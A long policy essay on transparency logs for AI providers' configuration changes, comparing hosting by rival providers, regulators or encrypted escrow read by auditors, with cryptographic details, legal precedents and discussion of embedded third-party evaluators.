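Rival AI providers could also keep logs for one another, as certificate authorities will do with mirrors. Each would get a place to log its own changes and have a commercial motive to report a competitor's misconduct. But each would also see the dates and model names in its competitors' entries before a launch. A cloud company that hosts a provider's models is a weaker choice, because it would be keeping the log for a large customer.

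These logs would have far fewer entries than the web's certificate logs. If 20 providers each made 20 changes a day, they would produce about 146,000 entries a year, and the web's certificate authorities produce more than that in roughly 20 minutes. The low volume makes it possible to fix several weaknesses of the web's system.

AI logs wouldn't need to issue promises to add entries later, because a provider can wait a few seconds for a log to add an entry and return an inclusion proof, which lets a verifier check that the entry is in the tree. This prevents a log operator from promising to publish an entry and never doing so. The operator could still show different versions of the log to different parties, known as a split view. The remedy is either witnesses or a second log, whose operator would also have to cheat.

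Second, every log could hold every entry. On the web, a certificate may be in any two of the approved logs, so a monitor has to read all of them to be sure of finding it. If AI providers had to submit each change to all four logs, anyone could compare the logs to find entries missing from one. The `old_hash` field in the sample entry for a prompt change records the hash of the version being replaced, so a gap in the sequence of versions would show that a change was missing from all the logs.

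Third, the rule could exclude the provider's own log from the count:

```
Accept a configuration only if
  - it has valid inclusion proofs from at least 2 approved logs
  - different organisations run those logs
  - the provider and its subsidiaries run neither of them
```

The provider would submit to all four logs but could release the change once two had responded, and monitors would raise an alarm if the entry was still missing from the others a day later. If each log is online 99% of the time and their outages are unrelated, fewer than two will be available about four times in a million. That would be much more likely if the logs shared a cloud supplier. Ben Laurie, a co-author of the Certificate Transparency specification, suggested a similar design, called a "Redundant Array of Inexpensive Logs", in Valsorda's 2024 thread. In that design, each log may be less reliable because certificates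 carry evidence from more of them.

Having several independent operators protects an AI provider against one that refuses or delays an entry, and witnesses can't provide that protection. It also preserves the record if one operator loses its data. However, four complete logs are little better than one log with several good witnesses at detecting rewritten history. Extra logs also don't correct false descriptions.

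The small number of AI providers creates problems that the web doesn't have. Hundreds of authorities use the certificate logs, so few of them have much influence over a log operator. If three or four AI companies paid for all the logs, an operator could lose much of its income by reporting one of them. Punishing a provider would also be harder. If browsers stop trusting a certificate authority, the websites that used it can get certificates from another, but a business that has built its products on one company's model can't replace it as easily.

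The most basic objection is that AI has no single equivalent to browsers, which enforce the web's rule by refusing to connect to sites that break it. Providers reach people through their own apps and interfaces, so large customers, app stores or governments would have to impose a rule requiring independent operators.

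## A regulator hosts the log

No rule currently requires AI providers to log their changes. A government can impose one, and it could also keep the log. Every provider would send its entries to a public authority, which would hold the signing key.

The best argument for having a regulator host the log is that a provider can leave a change out or misdescribe it, and no private operator or witness can prevent either fraud. A public authority can make it an offence to serve an unlogged configuration, send inspectors to compare the production servers with the log, and fine a provider for a false entry. A private company such as Cloudflare has none of these powers over Meta. Under these rules, an engineer who loosened a filter at night would have a legal duty to log the change by morning.

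A single authority would also see every provider's entries in one place. Suppose researchers publish a trick that gets past chatbots' filters on biological weapons. With a single log, an official can list the providers that have changed a filter since then and question the rest. The official could run the same search across twenty separate logs only if the logs shared a format and the official could find them all.

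A public log can also outlast the companies it covers. A patient harmed by a chatbot's advice in 2026 may not get to court until 2032, and by then the provider may have gone bankrupt or merged.

### Four records that states already require

Governments already make companies file records that resemble a configuration log in some respects.

| Record | Host | Who submits | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
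| EU database of content moderation decisions | European Commission | Online platforms | Anyone |
| EU database of high-risk AI systems | European Commission | Providers, and public bodies that use the systems | Anyone, except for some sensitive sections |
| China's algorithm and generative AI filings | Cyberspace Administration of China | Companies whose services can influence public opinion | Officials see the filings, the public sees lists |
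| US Consolidated Audit Trail | A company owned by stock exchanges and a brokers' regulator | Exchanges and brokers | Financial regulators |

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, offers the most evidence. When a platform removes a post or suspends an account, it must give reasons. As *Automated Transparency* (2024) explains, Article 24(5) requires it to send the decision and the reasons, "without undue delay", to a database that the Commission manages. The smallest companies are exempt. Earlier transparency reports gave only totals, usually for six months or more, whereas the database shows individual decisions.

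A public host can handle the volume of entries. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) analysed all 353.12 million statements that eight social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days, or about 3.5 million a day. At that rate, the database received as many entries in an hour as 20 AI providers would log in a year, by the earlier estimate.

Accuracy is a bigger problem. The same audit compared the entries with one another and with the platforms' own transparency reports, and found that a significant fraction of the data was inconsistent. For example, *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) notes that Facebook and Instagram described extensive use of fully automated moderation in their transparency reports but reported no fully automated actions to the database. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) cites a later, more complete study of social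 media, which found that platforms formally complied but left out many informative optional details.

So a legal duty to submit entries does not by itself make them true. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* blames self-reporting, which lets platforms choose what to disclose, and reporting tools that accept vague answers. A configuration log could avoid some of the vagueness by rejecting any entry that lacks a hash, an item type or the hash of the version it replaces, but the written description would still be as weak as the platforms' statements. Researchers caught the contradictions because the platforms had published two accounts of the same activity. An AI regulator could make similar checks possible by requiring safety reports to cite log entries.

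If the Commission altered an old entry, anyone who had already downloaded the data could detect the change. But they could not prove which copy was the original, because the database does not issue signed checkpoints. A checksum on the Commission's website would not prove it either, since the Commission could replace both the file and the checksum. The platform could check the entry against its own records. In principle, the user who received the platform's notice could also check it, but the public entries leave out personal data and are hard to match to a person.

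The EU's AI Act provides for another Commission database, for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers must register a system before putting it on the market, and public bodies must register their use of one. The public entries include the provider's name, the system's purpose, a short account of its data and logic, and usually its instructions for use. Entries on law enforcement, migration and border control go into a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Providers of systems for critical infrastructure register with national authorities instead.

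This database will be more a catalogue of products than a history of changes. Providers have to keep their entries up to date, but a new system prompt would rarely alter any of the fields, and a general chatbot would not appear because it is usually not high-risk. One field is for a reference that makes the system traceable. A provider could put a hash there, but the Act requires neither a hash nor signed checkpoints. Outsiders could therefore detect an altered entry only if they had saved the earlier version, which they could never do for the restricted section. Registration was due to become compulsory in August 2026, but EU legislators have since moved to postpone it to 2 December 2027, so the database has no real track record yet.

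China's filings come closer to recording changes. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms can sway public opinion or mobilise people have had to file details within ten working days of launching a service, and report any change to those details within ten working days of the change. Since August 2023, public generative AI services with similar influence have also needed a security assessment and a filing. By the end of March 2025, 346 of these services had completed their filings.

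The Chinese agency publishes lists of the services and short descriptions of the algorithms, but it doesn't publish the full filings, which include the companies' own safety assessments. An outsider who saved a published list could notice a later change to it, but only the company that made a filing could notice a change to the unpublished part. A company that needs the agency's approval has little reason to complain.

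The US Consolidated Audit Trail shows that a government can require a record without hosting it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered the trail's creation in 2012, two years after a sudden market crash that regulators struggled to reconstruct. The trail tracks orders and trades in US stocks and options from start to finish. The exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that supervises brokers, own the company responsible for the trail, and a FINRA subsidiary operates the trail.

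By 2024 the trail's budget had reached nearly $250 million a year. The SEC had approved a formula in 2023 that split the cost between exchanges and brokers but let the exchanges pass their share on to the brokers. A brokers' trade association and the trading firm Citadel Securities sued, and in July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the approval, partly because the SEC had not justified letting brokers bear the whole cost.

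Critics also objected to linking investors' identities to their trades in a single database. In February 2025 the SEC stopped requiring most individual investors' names, addresses and birth years, and later that year its chairman ordered a review of the whole system. The public cannot read the trail, so it cannot detect an alteration. A broker could use its own records to dispute a changed entry, but only if a regulator showed it the entry.

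### What the American bills would require

Three proposals in the US Congress would give the Commerce Department authority over the most advanced AI models. Each would create a regulator in the department to establish evaluations, and each would let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced one of them, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Trahan has since revised it. The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out these duties on records and access:

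- A developer must publish a report on its own website when it deploys a frontier model that is new or substantially modified. The report covers the release date, the intended use, any substantial modification and the results of risk assessments.
- The developer may redact trade secrets and security details, but must justify each redaction, keep the removed information for at least five years and send the regulator an unredacted copy.
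- A large developer must hire an independent auditor every year and give it access to the records, staff and systems it needs. The developer may forbid the auditor to copy or remove material.
- A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred.
- A developer that breaks these rules, for example by knowingly making a false statement in a report on a model, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately.

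Under this scheme the developer hosts its own reports and the regulator receives the full versions. The text is less clear about audits, because one clause gives officials a redacted audit report while the general rule on redactions seems to entitle the regulator to the unredacted one.

These duties would not cover most of what a configuration log records. A modification is "substantial" only if it significantly changes how a model is deployed and requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The bill's examples are releasing the weights, adding a feature and enabling a new kind of fine-tuning. A changed system prompt or routing rule would rarely qualify. Critical safety incidents include unauthorized changes to a model's weights but not to its prompt, so the edit that preceded Grok's antisemitic comments would probably not have counted. The bill would also create a public register of large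 developers, but it would not list their models or configurations.

The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December 2026, would go further by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model and having independent organisations test it. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would have government evaluators inside the companies test the models. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) also proposes incident reporting, greater transparency and civil penalties.

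Neither that announcement nor the comparison by Hashim and colleagues mentions a log of configuration changes. But approval before release means little if the regulator cannot tell whether the system the public is using is the one it approved. The MONITOR Act's licensing scheme therefore needs a configuration log more than the FRONTIER Act's reports do.

### Theft, capture and delay

A regulator that hosted the log would hold every provider's records in one place, where a thief could take them all. In 2016 intruders broke into EDGAR, the SEC's system for company filings, and stole unpublished results that traders then used to buy and sell shares. A log made up mostly of hashes would be a less valuable target, but rivals and investors would still want to see the model names and dates early.

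The danger grows with the amount of content the state demands. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* summarises a Senate bill that would require developers to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights on request. Someone who stole that collection could run the models. A regulator that only wants a reliable history should collect hashes and leave the contents with the developers.

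A failure at a single host would also affect every provider. The US government shut down for 43 days in late 2025. An automated log might keep running through a shutdown, but if it broke, there might be no staff to repair it. If providers needed proof from the log before loading a new configuration, none of them could fix a filter until the log was working again.

Industry might also gain too much influence over the host, though this risk does not obviously make a public host worse than a private one. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* argues that evaluations by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, "are not independent of industry influence". The article calls for research capacity outside the industry, but the nonprofit evaluator METR, its example of rigorous outside work, receives computing credits from AI companies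 it works with. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that with only about five frontier companies to assess, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones.

Companies will try to shape the rules. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes a draft federal bill that the AI company Anthropic circulated to lawmakers, and argues that it is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Lobbying over a bill does not show that anyone has captured a regulator. But a captured regulator could protect companies without tampering with the log, by defining a reportable change narrowly or declining to punish false entries. Every inclusion proof would still be valid.

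Political pressure could affect the record. In early 2025, after a change of administration, US health agencies removed or altered public datasets, and outsiders documented some of the changes by comparing the datasets with archived copies. A minister might likewise want to hide when a government chatbot received a new instruction. The state buys from AI companies as well as regulating them, so it has its own reasons to hide some configurations. Under the July FRONTIER text, the Secretary of Commerce, a political appointee, would choose the official in charge.

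The last objection is that governments build things slowly. The SEC adopted its rule requiring the Consolidated Audit Trail in 2012, but the exchanges didn't choose a company to build it until 2017, and they replaced that company two years later. Brokers began reporting only in 2020. The trail is an extreme case because it can receive hundreds of billions of records in a day. A configuration log would be tiny by comparison and could use existing free software.

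A regulator that hosts the log may find it harder to get staff than servers. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that one new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would write the rules, receive incident reports and registrations, and license the organisations that assess developers. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the July bill establishes this office in a single line of its definitions, yet calls for the main regulations within 180 days. The SAFE AI Act allows more time, but Hashim and colleagues call the 18-month wait for most of its measures its biggest problem. Adding a log to either regulator's duties would delay some of its work.

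### The regulator as one witness among several

Most of a regulator's advantages come from its legal powers, which it can use without holding the log's key. Under the DSA, for example, very large platforms must keep public archives of the advertisements they show, and in December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for defects in its archive. A legislature could likewise require AI providers to log their changes in a common format, with penalties for false or missing entries, while the providers or outside companies kept the logs.

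The regulator could then act as a witness. The important decision is how much weight to give its signature. The example provider's earlier trust policy required three signatures from four outside witnesses. One way to add the regulator is to treat it like the others:

```
group    outsiders 4 regulator university consumers insurer web-charity
quorum   outsiders
```

Another is to make its signature compulsory:

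```
group    private 3 university consumers insurer web-charity
group    both    2 regulator private
quorum   both
```

In the second policy, the group "both" requires signatures from the regulator and at least three of the four witnesses in the private group.

Under either policy, the provider could create a split view, with two conflicting checkpoints accepted, only if at least three witnesses signed both versions. Under the compulsory rule, one of the three would have to be the regulator. Adding the regulator as a fifth witness but still accepting any three signatures would be a mistake, because two sets of three may have only one witness in common, and a single dishonest witness could then be enough to allow a split view.

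On the earlier assumptions about witnesses' uptime, requiring the regulator's signature would block about one release in a hundred, compared with about one in a thousand under the four-out-of-five rule. It would also let a government stop any release by withholding its signature. Legislators should grant that power openly, if at all, rather than hide it in a text file. Treating the regulator as an ordinary witness seems better.

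The regulator should also keep a full copy of every log. At roughly 500 bytes an entry, 20 providers making 20 changes a day would produce less than 100 megabytes a year. The copy would let officials search across providers and would survive a provider's bankruptcy. If the regulator altered its copy, the roots would no longer match the checkpoints that other witnesses had signed. The July FRONTIER text would let state attorneys general opt in to receive the incident reports that go to the federal regulator. A similar rule for log entries would give the states copies that the federal regulator could not secretly change.

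A provider that serves many countries could have several national regulators among its witnesses. That would make it harder for one government to falsify the log's history, though each government could still issue orders to companies in its territory.

Some governments will insist on hosting the log anyway. They can still use a Merkle tree and have universities, foreign regulators and consumer groups cosign its checkpoints. Existing databases could adopt part of this with little effort. If the Commission logged a hash of each day's DSA data and had outsiders cosign the checkpoint, a researcher with an old download could prove that the Commission had since changed that day's data.

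## A log in escrow that only auditors can read

A regulator can't read prompts from their hashes, but collecting the prompts themselves would make it a target for thieves. An escrowed log is meant to avoid both problems. The provider encrypts the log's contents, and only named auditors have the key. The checkpoints are public, so anyone can confirm that the log's history hasn't changed. Almost anyone could run the server, because an outside operator can't read the contents.

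Providers have two main reasons to want the log's contents hidden. A rival could copy a long system prompt that took months of testing, and filters are easier to evade once they are public. Someone with a copy of the classifier, the model that scores each request for danger, can try millions of wordings on their own computer, where the provider cannot see the attempts or close the account. The second reason seems stronger. Anthropic began publishing the system prompts of its consumer apps in 2024, but few people would want a company to publish its filter for questions about biological weapons.

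Meta logs only hashes of its private prompts and weights, so outsiders can't judge the contents. Supporters of escrow argue that anyone could check that the record is intact, while only a few trusted auditors read it to check that it is true.

### Guessing a prompt from its hash

The earlier sample entry for the medical prompt contains a plain hash of the new text, so a rival can test guesses at the text against it. Suppose last month's 400-word prompt has leaked and the rival suspects that one word has changed. Trying 50,000 common words in each of the 400 places gives 20 million candidates. A modern graphics card can hash them all in a fraction of a second, and the candidate whose hash matches the public entry is the new prompt. If two words had changed, the search would take a few days. Settings are even easier to guess, because a filter threshold between 0.00 and 1.00, in steps of 0.01,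 has only 101 possible values.

A salted hash, called a commitment, prevents this:

```
C = H(r, m)
```

Here m is the content, r is a salt of 32 random bytes, and C is the value that goes into the log. The rival now has to guess the salt as well as the prompt, and the salt alone has 2^256 possible values. The provider can later open the commitment by revealing r and m, which lets anyone recompute C. The provider cannot pass off a milder prompt as the original, because it would have to find a second pair of r and m with the same hash.

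Each entry needs a new salt, because anyone who learned a reused salt from one opened entry could go back to guessing the contents of the others. Every salt must also have the same length. If lengths could vary, the provider could log one instruction and later claim to have logged its opposite. For example, a salt ending in "Never " followed by the prompt "recommend the sponsor's clinics" would give the same hash as that salt without "Never " followed by the prompt "Never recommend the sponsor's clinics".

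### How an auditor opens an entry

The auditors also need a way to read m. To log the new prompt, the provider would do the following:

1. It chooses r and computes C.
2. It encrypts r and m with a one-time key, and encrypts that key to the auditors' public key.
3. It sends the encrypted pieces, together called the deposit, to a custodian.
4. It submits this entry to the log:

```
item          system prompt
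description   "Shorter answers to medical questions"
commitment    C
deposit_hash  H(deposit)
```

The custodian keeps deposits outside the log because a log never deletes anything. If the deposits were public, someone who stole the auditors' key in 2036 could read every prompt since 2026. Weights probably shouldn't leave the provider, since a thief could run them. Auditors can check the weights on the provider's premises.

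An auditor who wants to examine the entry takes five steps:

1. Check the entry's inclusion proof against a checkpoint that witnesses have cosigned.
2. Fetch the deposit and compare its hash with the one in the entry.
3. Decrypt the deposit to obtain r and m.
4. Compute H(r, m) and compare it with C.
5. Read m, and compare it with the description and with what the production servers are running.

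Anyone can do the first step. With hardware attestation, a serving machine can also compute C from the prompt and salt it has loaded and include C in its signed report. A customer can then confirm, without seeing the prompt, that the machine loaded the logged one.

The supporters' claim therefore holds for the history of the log and, with attestation, for the match between log and machine. It fails at the fifth step, because a customer cannot tell whether "Shorter answers to medical questions" is a fair description and has to take an auditor's word for it.

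### Sello's encrypted receipts

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) describes Sello, a protocol that already combines encryption with a public, witnessed log. Sello records the actions of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by calling online services. An agent's own activity log is poor evidence because a compromised agent can falsify it. In Sello, each service the agent calls signs a receipt for the call, encrypts it to the agent owner's key, and publishes it in the log. The owner later finds the receipts, checks the signatures and decrypts them.

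Encryption adds little overhead. A receipt takes up 467 bytes, because it contains hashes of the agent's inputs and outputs instead of the data. On a laptop, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took about 0.28 milliseconds. The tests used a local stand-in for the log, so they leave out network delays, but an AI provider that changes its configuration 20 times a day could ignore overhead many times larger.

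Anyone reading the log can still see which service signed each receipt and a reference computed by hashing the agent's access token. Figuera requires the token to contain at least 128 bits of unpredictable data, for the same reason that a short prompt needs a salt. Readers of an escrowed configuration log would also see the date and type of each change, which might reveal an upcoming launch.

A search of Sello's log, like a search of other logs, can omit matching entries without the owner noticing. Figuera suggests downloading the whole log, using several logs, or having the log sign a statement that its results are complete. A configuration log is small enough to download in full, so an auditor should never ask the provider or the operator for a list of "relevant" entries.

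Sello has an advantage over an escrowed configuration log because the service that writes its receipts is independent of the agent, whereas an AI provider writes the log entries about itself. Encrypting those entries does not make them more truthful. No one has shown that companies will volunteer for such a system, either. Figuera puts Sello's adoption in 2026 at zero and suggests that a legal mandate might change that. A proposed extension, not yet built, would also encrypt each receipt to a regulator's key, so that the regulator could read it during an audit without the owner's help.

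### Splitting the key among auditors

A single auditor with the whole key could lose it, sell it or read entries for no good reason. Secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, splits a key so that a chosen number of people must cooperate to use it.

Suppose the key is the number 7 and any two of three auditors should be able to recover it. The auditors' software picks a random line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 5x, and gives each auditor one point:

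```
auditor 1    x = 1    y = 12
auditor 2    x = 2    y = 17
auditor 3    x = 3    y = 22
```

Auditors 1 and 3 can see that y rises by 10 over two steps, or 5 per step, so they go back one step from 12 to get 7. Auditor 1 alone learns nothing useful, because a line through (1, 12) could cross the y-axis anywhere. Real systems do the same arithmetic with numbers that wrap around at a very large prime. To require three auditors, the software uses a parabola instead of a line.

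If two auditors put the key back together on one computer, whoever controls that computer can open every deposit. Threshold decryption avoids this. Each auditor applies their share of the key to one deposit and passes on the partial result, and two partial results open only that deposit. The auditors should also generate their shares jointly, since anyone who created the whole key and then split it could keep a copy.

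Requiring more auditors to open the log makes a leak less likely but increases the risk of losing the contents. The table assumes that over ten years each auditor has a 5% chance of losing a share and a 5% chance of leaking it, and that these events are unrelated.

| Who can open a deposit | Chance that nobody can open it | Chance that the contents leak |
|---|---|---|
| One auditor, who holds the only key | 5% | 5% |
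| Any one of three | 0.01% | 14% |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| All three together | 14% | 0.01% |

Two out of three is the best of these rules. Requiring all three could make years of records unreadable if one auditor went bankrupt, though it looks safest to a provider worried about leaks.

Losing the key does less damage here than in Sello, where a lost key makes all past receipts permanently unreadable. A provider that has kept r and m can still reveal them, and anyone can check them against C. But a provider with something to hide can claim to have lost its copy too, so the auditors should open an old entry every few months to confirm that their shares still work.

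Leaks are a realistic danger. METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its access keys for public models. In May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses.

A commitment makes a leak worse for the provider, because a thief who publishes the prompt and its salt also proves that the prompt is genuine. The provider also can't trace a leak by giving each auditor a slightly different copy, since every copy has to match the same commitment. The custodian should at least record who fetched each deposit and when.

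### When each party holds only half

When two auditors combine their shares of a split key, both see the whole prompt, whereas splitting the information itself lets each auditor see only a part, and perhaps nobody ever sees the whole.

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese national system that splits information in this way. The system ties each AI agent to a verified person without revealing the person's identity to the services the agent uses. The Ministry of Public Security can match a reference number to a person but does not know which agents the person runs. The State Information Center, a public institution under China's economic planning agency, can match the same number to an agent but does not know who the person is. To trace an agent, a legal authority first compels the State Information Center to disclose the number and then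 compels the ministry to identify the person.

This protects against a thief or a corrupt official in either agency, but it also prevents a full audit. Each agency can log its own half of a trace. At present nobody, including any oversight body, can combine the two logs into a complete record, because that would mean holding both halves. He and colleagues say that the system lacks "combinable end-to-end auditability" and that better auditing would partly conflict with better privacy. As a possible remedy, they suggest an oversight body with the legal power to demand and compare both logs.

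The paper has four authors, who work for a technology company, an organisation data service, the State Information Center and the body that runs China's internet addresses. This makes its candour about the weaknesses somewhat more credible. The paper describes a system built for launch in the third quarter of 2026 and reports no measurements from actual use.

An AI provider might propose a similar split, with one auditor for prompts and another for routing rules. Suppose the prompt includes an instruction to pass difficult medical questions to a "specialist model", and a routing rule sends those requests to the cheapest model available. Each looks harmless alone, and only someone who reads both will notice the problem. Auditors should therefore share the key to the whole log rather than divide its contents.

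He and colleagues concede that threshold cryptography would resist abuse better than their design. They chose the institutional split because the ministry's service already returned only a reference number, and a threshold scheme would have required rebuilding national infrastructure. They also cite the work of managing keys across institutions and the risk that too few key holders will be available for a legitimate request. Both problems look manageable for a small log with three auditors.

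### Junk deposits and auditors who never look

A provider can encrypt random bytes and log a hash of the ciphertext. The public can't distinguish this entry from any other, so the fraud goes undetected until an auditor tries to decrypt the ciphertext.

The domain name system has a tested remedy. Many websites' owners are recorded only in the databases of the companies that register names, and when one such company, RegisterFly, collapsed in 2007, many customers struggled to keep their names. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names, requires these companies to deposit copies of their data with escrow agents. Its standard contract for registries, which operate endings such as .org, requires a full copy every Sunday and at least the changes on other days. The registry signs each file and encrypts it to the agent's key. The agent decrypts the file, checks that the data is complete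 and correctly formatted, and reports the result to ICANN.

Auditors' software could do the same with configuration deposits by opening each one on arrival, recomputing C, and publishing only whether it matched. This would catch junk within minutes, before anyone had read the prompt. But enough auditors would have to keep their shares on machines connected to the internet, where they are easier to steal. And just as the domain-name check accepts a false owner's name in the right format, this check would accept a deposit that matches C even if the provider serves something else.

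To find false entries, somebody has to compare their contents with the live system, and auditors may not have time to do this for every entry. Suppose 1,000 entries include 10 false ones, and the auditors open 100 at random. The chance that they miss all 10 is:

```
(900/1000) × (899/999) × (898/998) × ... × (891/991) = 0.35
```

Each fraction is the chance that one more false entry falls among the 900 left unopened, given that all the earlier ones did. The auditors therefore have about a 65% chance of opening at least one false entry. Opening 300 entries raises the chance to about 97%.

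| Entries opened out of 1,000 | If 1 is false | If 3 are false | If 10 are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 27% | 65% |
| 300 | 30% | 66% | 97% |
| 500 | 50% | 88% | 99.9% |

Random sampling is good at catching a provider that lies often but is likely to miss a single lie, so an auditor should open every change to the main product's system prompt and filters and sample only the rest. The figures also depend on auditors recognising every false entry they open. If they notice only half, the 65% falls to about 40%. Sampling cannot find a change that the provider never logged.

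The provider must not be able to predict the sample. The auditors should therefore wait until witnesses have cosigned the checkpoint, and then choose the sample with a number from a public random-number service. Deriving the sample from the log's root hash would be a mistake. The provider can't choose the root directly, but it can keep changing a salt and recomputing the root until the resulting sample misses every false entry. With 100 entries opened, about one attempt in three would miss all ten false entries. Even with 300, the provider would need about 36 attempts on average, which a computer can make in well under a second.

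An auditor might also skip the work and approve everything. From outside, a lazy audit and a careful one look the same. One remedy is for the auditors to sign a short statement for each entry they open and add it to the log:

```
entry            2
opened           2026-12-14
matches C        yes
matches servers  yes
description      misleading
signed           (auditors 1 and 3)
```

The statement reveals nothing about the wording, so the provider has little excuse for censoring it. But a dishonest auditor can sign one without checking the log entries. A second auditor could test for this by having the provider plant a few entries with known errors, much as airports test baggage screeners with fake weapons. An auditor who approved those entries would have to explain why.

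### Who the auditors could be

The SEC's Rule 17a-4, which governs how American brokers keep records, is a precedent for giving an outsider standing access to them. From 1997, a broker that stored its records electronically had to give at least one outside party access to them, and that party promised regulators in writing to supply the records if the broker did not. The outsider never had to read or judge the records. This arrangement helps when a company refuses to cooperate or goes bankrupt, but not when its records are false.

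In 2022 the SEC let brokers name one of their own senior executives instead of an outside party, after industry groups complained that outside access was a security risk. An AI regulator should expect the same request. If the regulator agreed, the provider would again be the only party able to open the log.

The largest AI developers have recently moved the other way and given outsiders access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. Its reasoning is close to the case for escrow. The company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so evaluators see the information and share their evidence and conclusions. Anthropic wants the evaluators to be expert and independent, which includes holding no equity in the company. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase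 of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models.

The terms differ a good deal. Those for METR at Anthropic come partly from three press reports: 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The other two rows draw on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and further terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

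| Evaluator | Access | Redaction | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with nearly the same tools as the company's own risk team | Anthropic can require some redactions | Anthropic has no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Two reports. Apollo can use what employees say only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo confirms it independently |
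| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal evaluations | OpenAI may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

METR's record suggests that an evaluator can read secret material and still disagree in public. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, although METR agreed with that conclusion on other evidence. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". An auditor might find the same kind of small, checkable error in a configuration log. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed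 Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Redaction is the weak point of this arrangement. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, which it described as confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions and list which important evidence it could not discuss. An evaluator can also judge the redactions themselves. In March, METR (2026) had Anthropic's unredacted report on sabotage risks and assessed the scope of the redactions and the reasons given for them.

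Redaction should matter less for a configuration log than for evidence about how fast a company's research is accelerating. That evidence is hard to describe without revealing something confidential, but a finding that entry 2 does not match the servers contains no secret. A contract for log auditors could let the provider redact quotations from a prompt but forbid any change to the signed yes-or-no results.

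Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that this sort of private judgement is good enough. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, so Cotra wants the evidence itself to be public. The objection is strongest when auditors have to decide whether a secret prompt or filter is safe, since experts may well disagree. It is much weaker when they only have to check whether a deposit matches its commitment, because every competent auditor should get the same answer.

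OpenAI's programme is further from what an escrowed log would need. Mowshowitz reports that the initial assessments focus on models during training and internal use, whereas a configuration log covers what customers receive. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant further access, though Transluce will publish its requests and which ones OpenAI declined. Transluce's complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

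*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. A delay is sensible if an auditor finds a gap in a filter, because publishing it at once would help people exploit it. But a delay makes no sense if the auditor finds that the provider deposited junk in escrow, because the provider could quietly replace it before anyone else found out.

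A more basic mismatch is that an assessment lasts weeks, while the log runs for years. A provider that makes 20 changes a day would log about 840 during a six-week assessment and about 7,300 in a year. It could behave well during the assessment and change the prompt the day after the evaluators left. An escrowed log therefore needs auditors who have access for years, but the organisations best able to keep a key safe for that long may not be the best at reading prompts. A provider could give shares of the key to stable institutions, such as a university, an accounting firm and a regulator, and have them open entries for specialist evaluators who change every year or two. The evaluators would never hold a share, so one who leaked could expose only the entries they had read.

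## How many parties must collude, and how independent they are

An auditor who secretly works with the provider can do more harm than one who leaks, because the public has to take the auditor's word for what the entries contain. One way to compare the six arrangements is to count the accomplices the provider would need to cheat.

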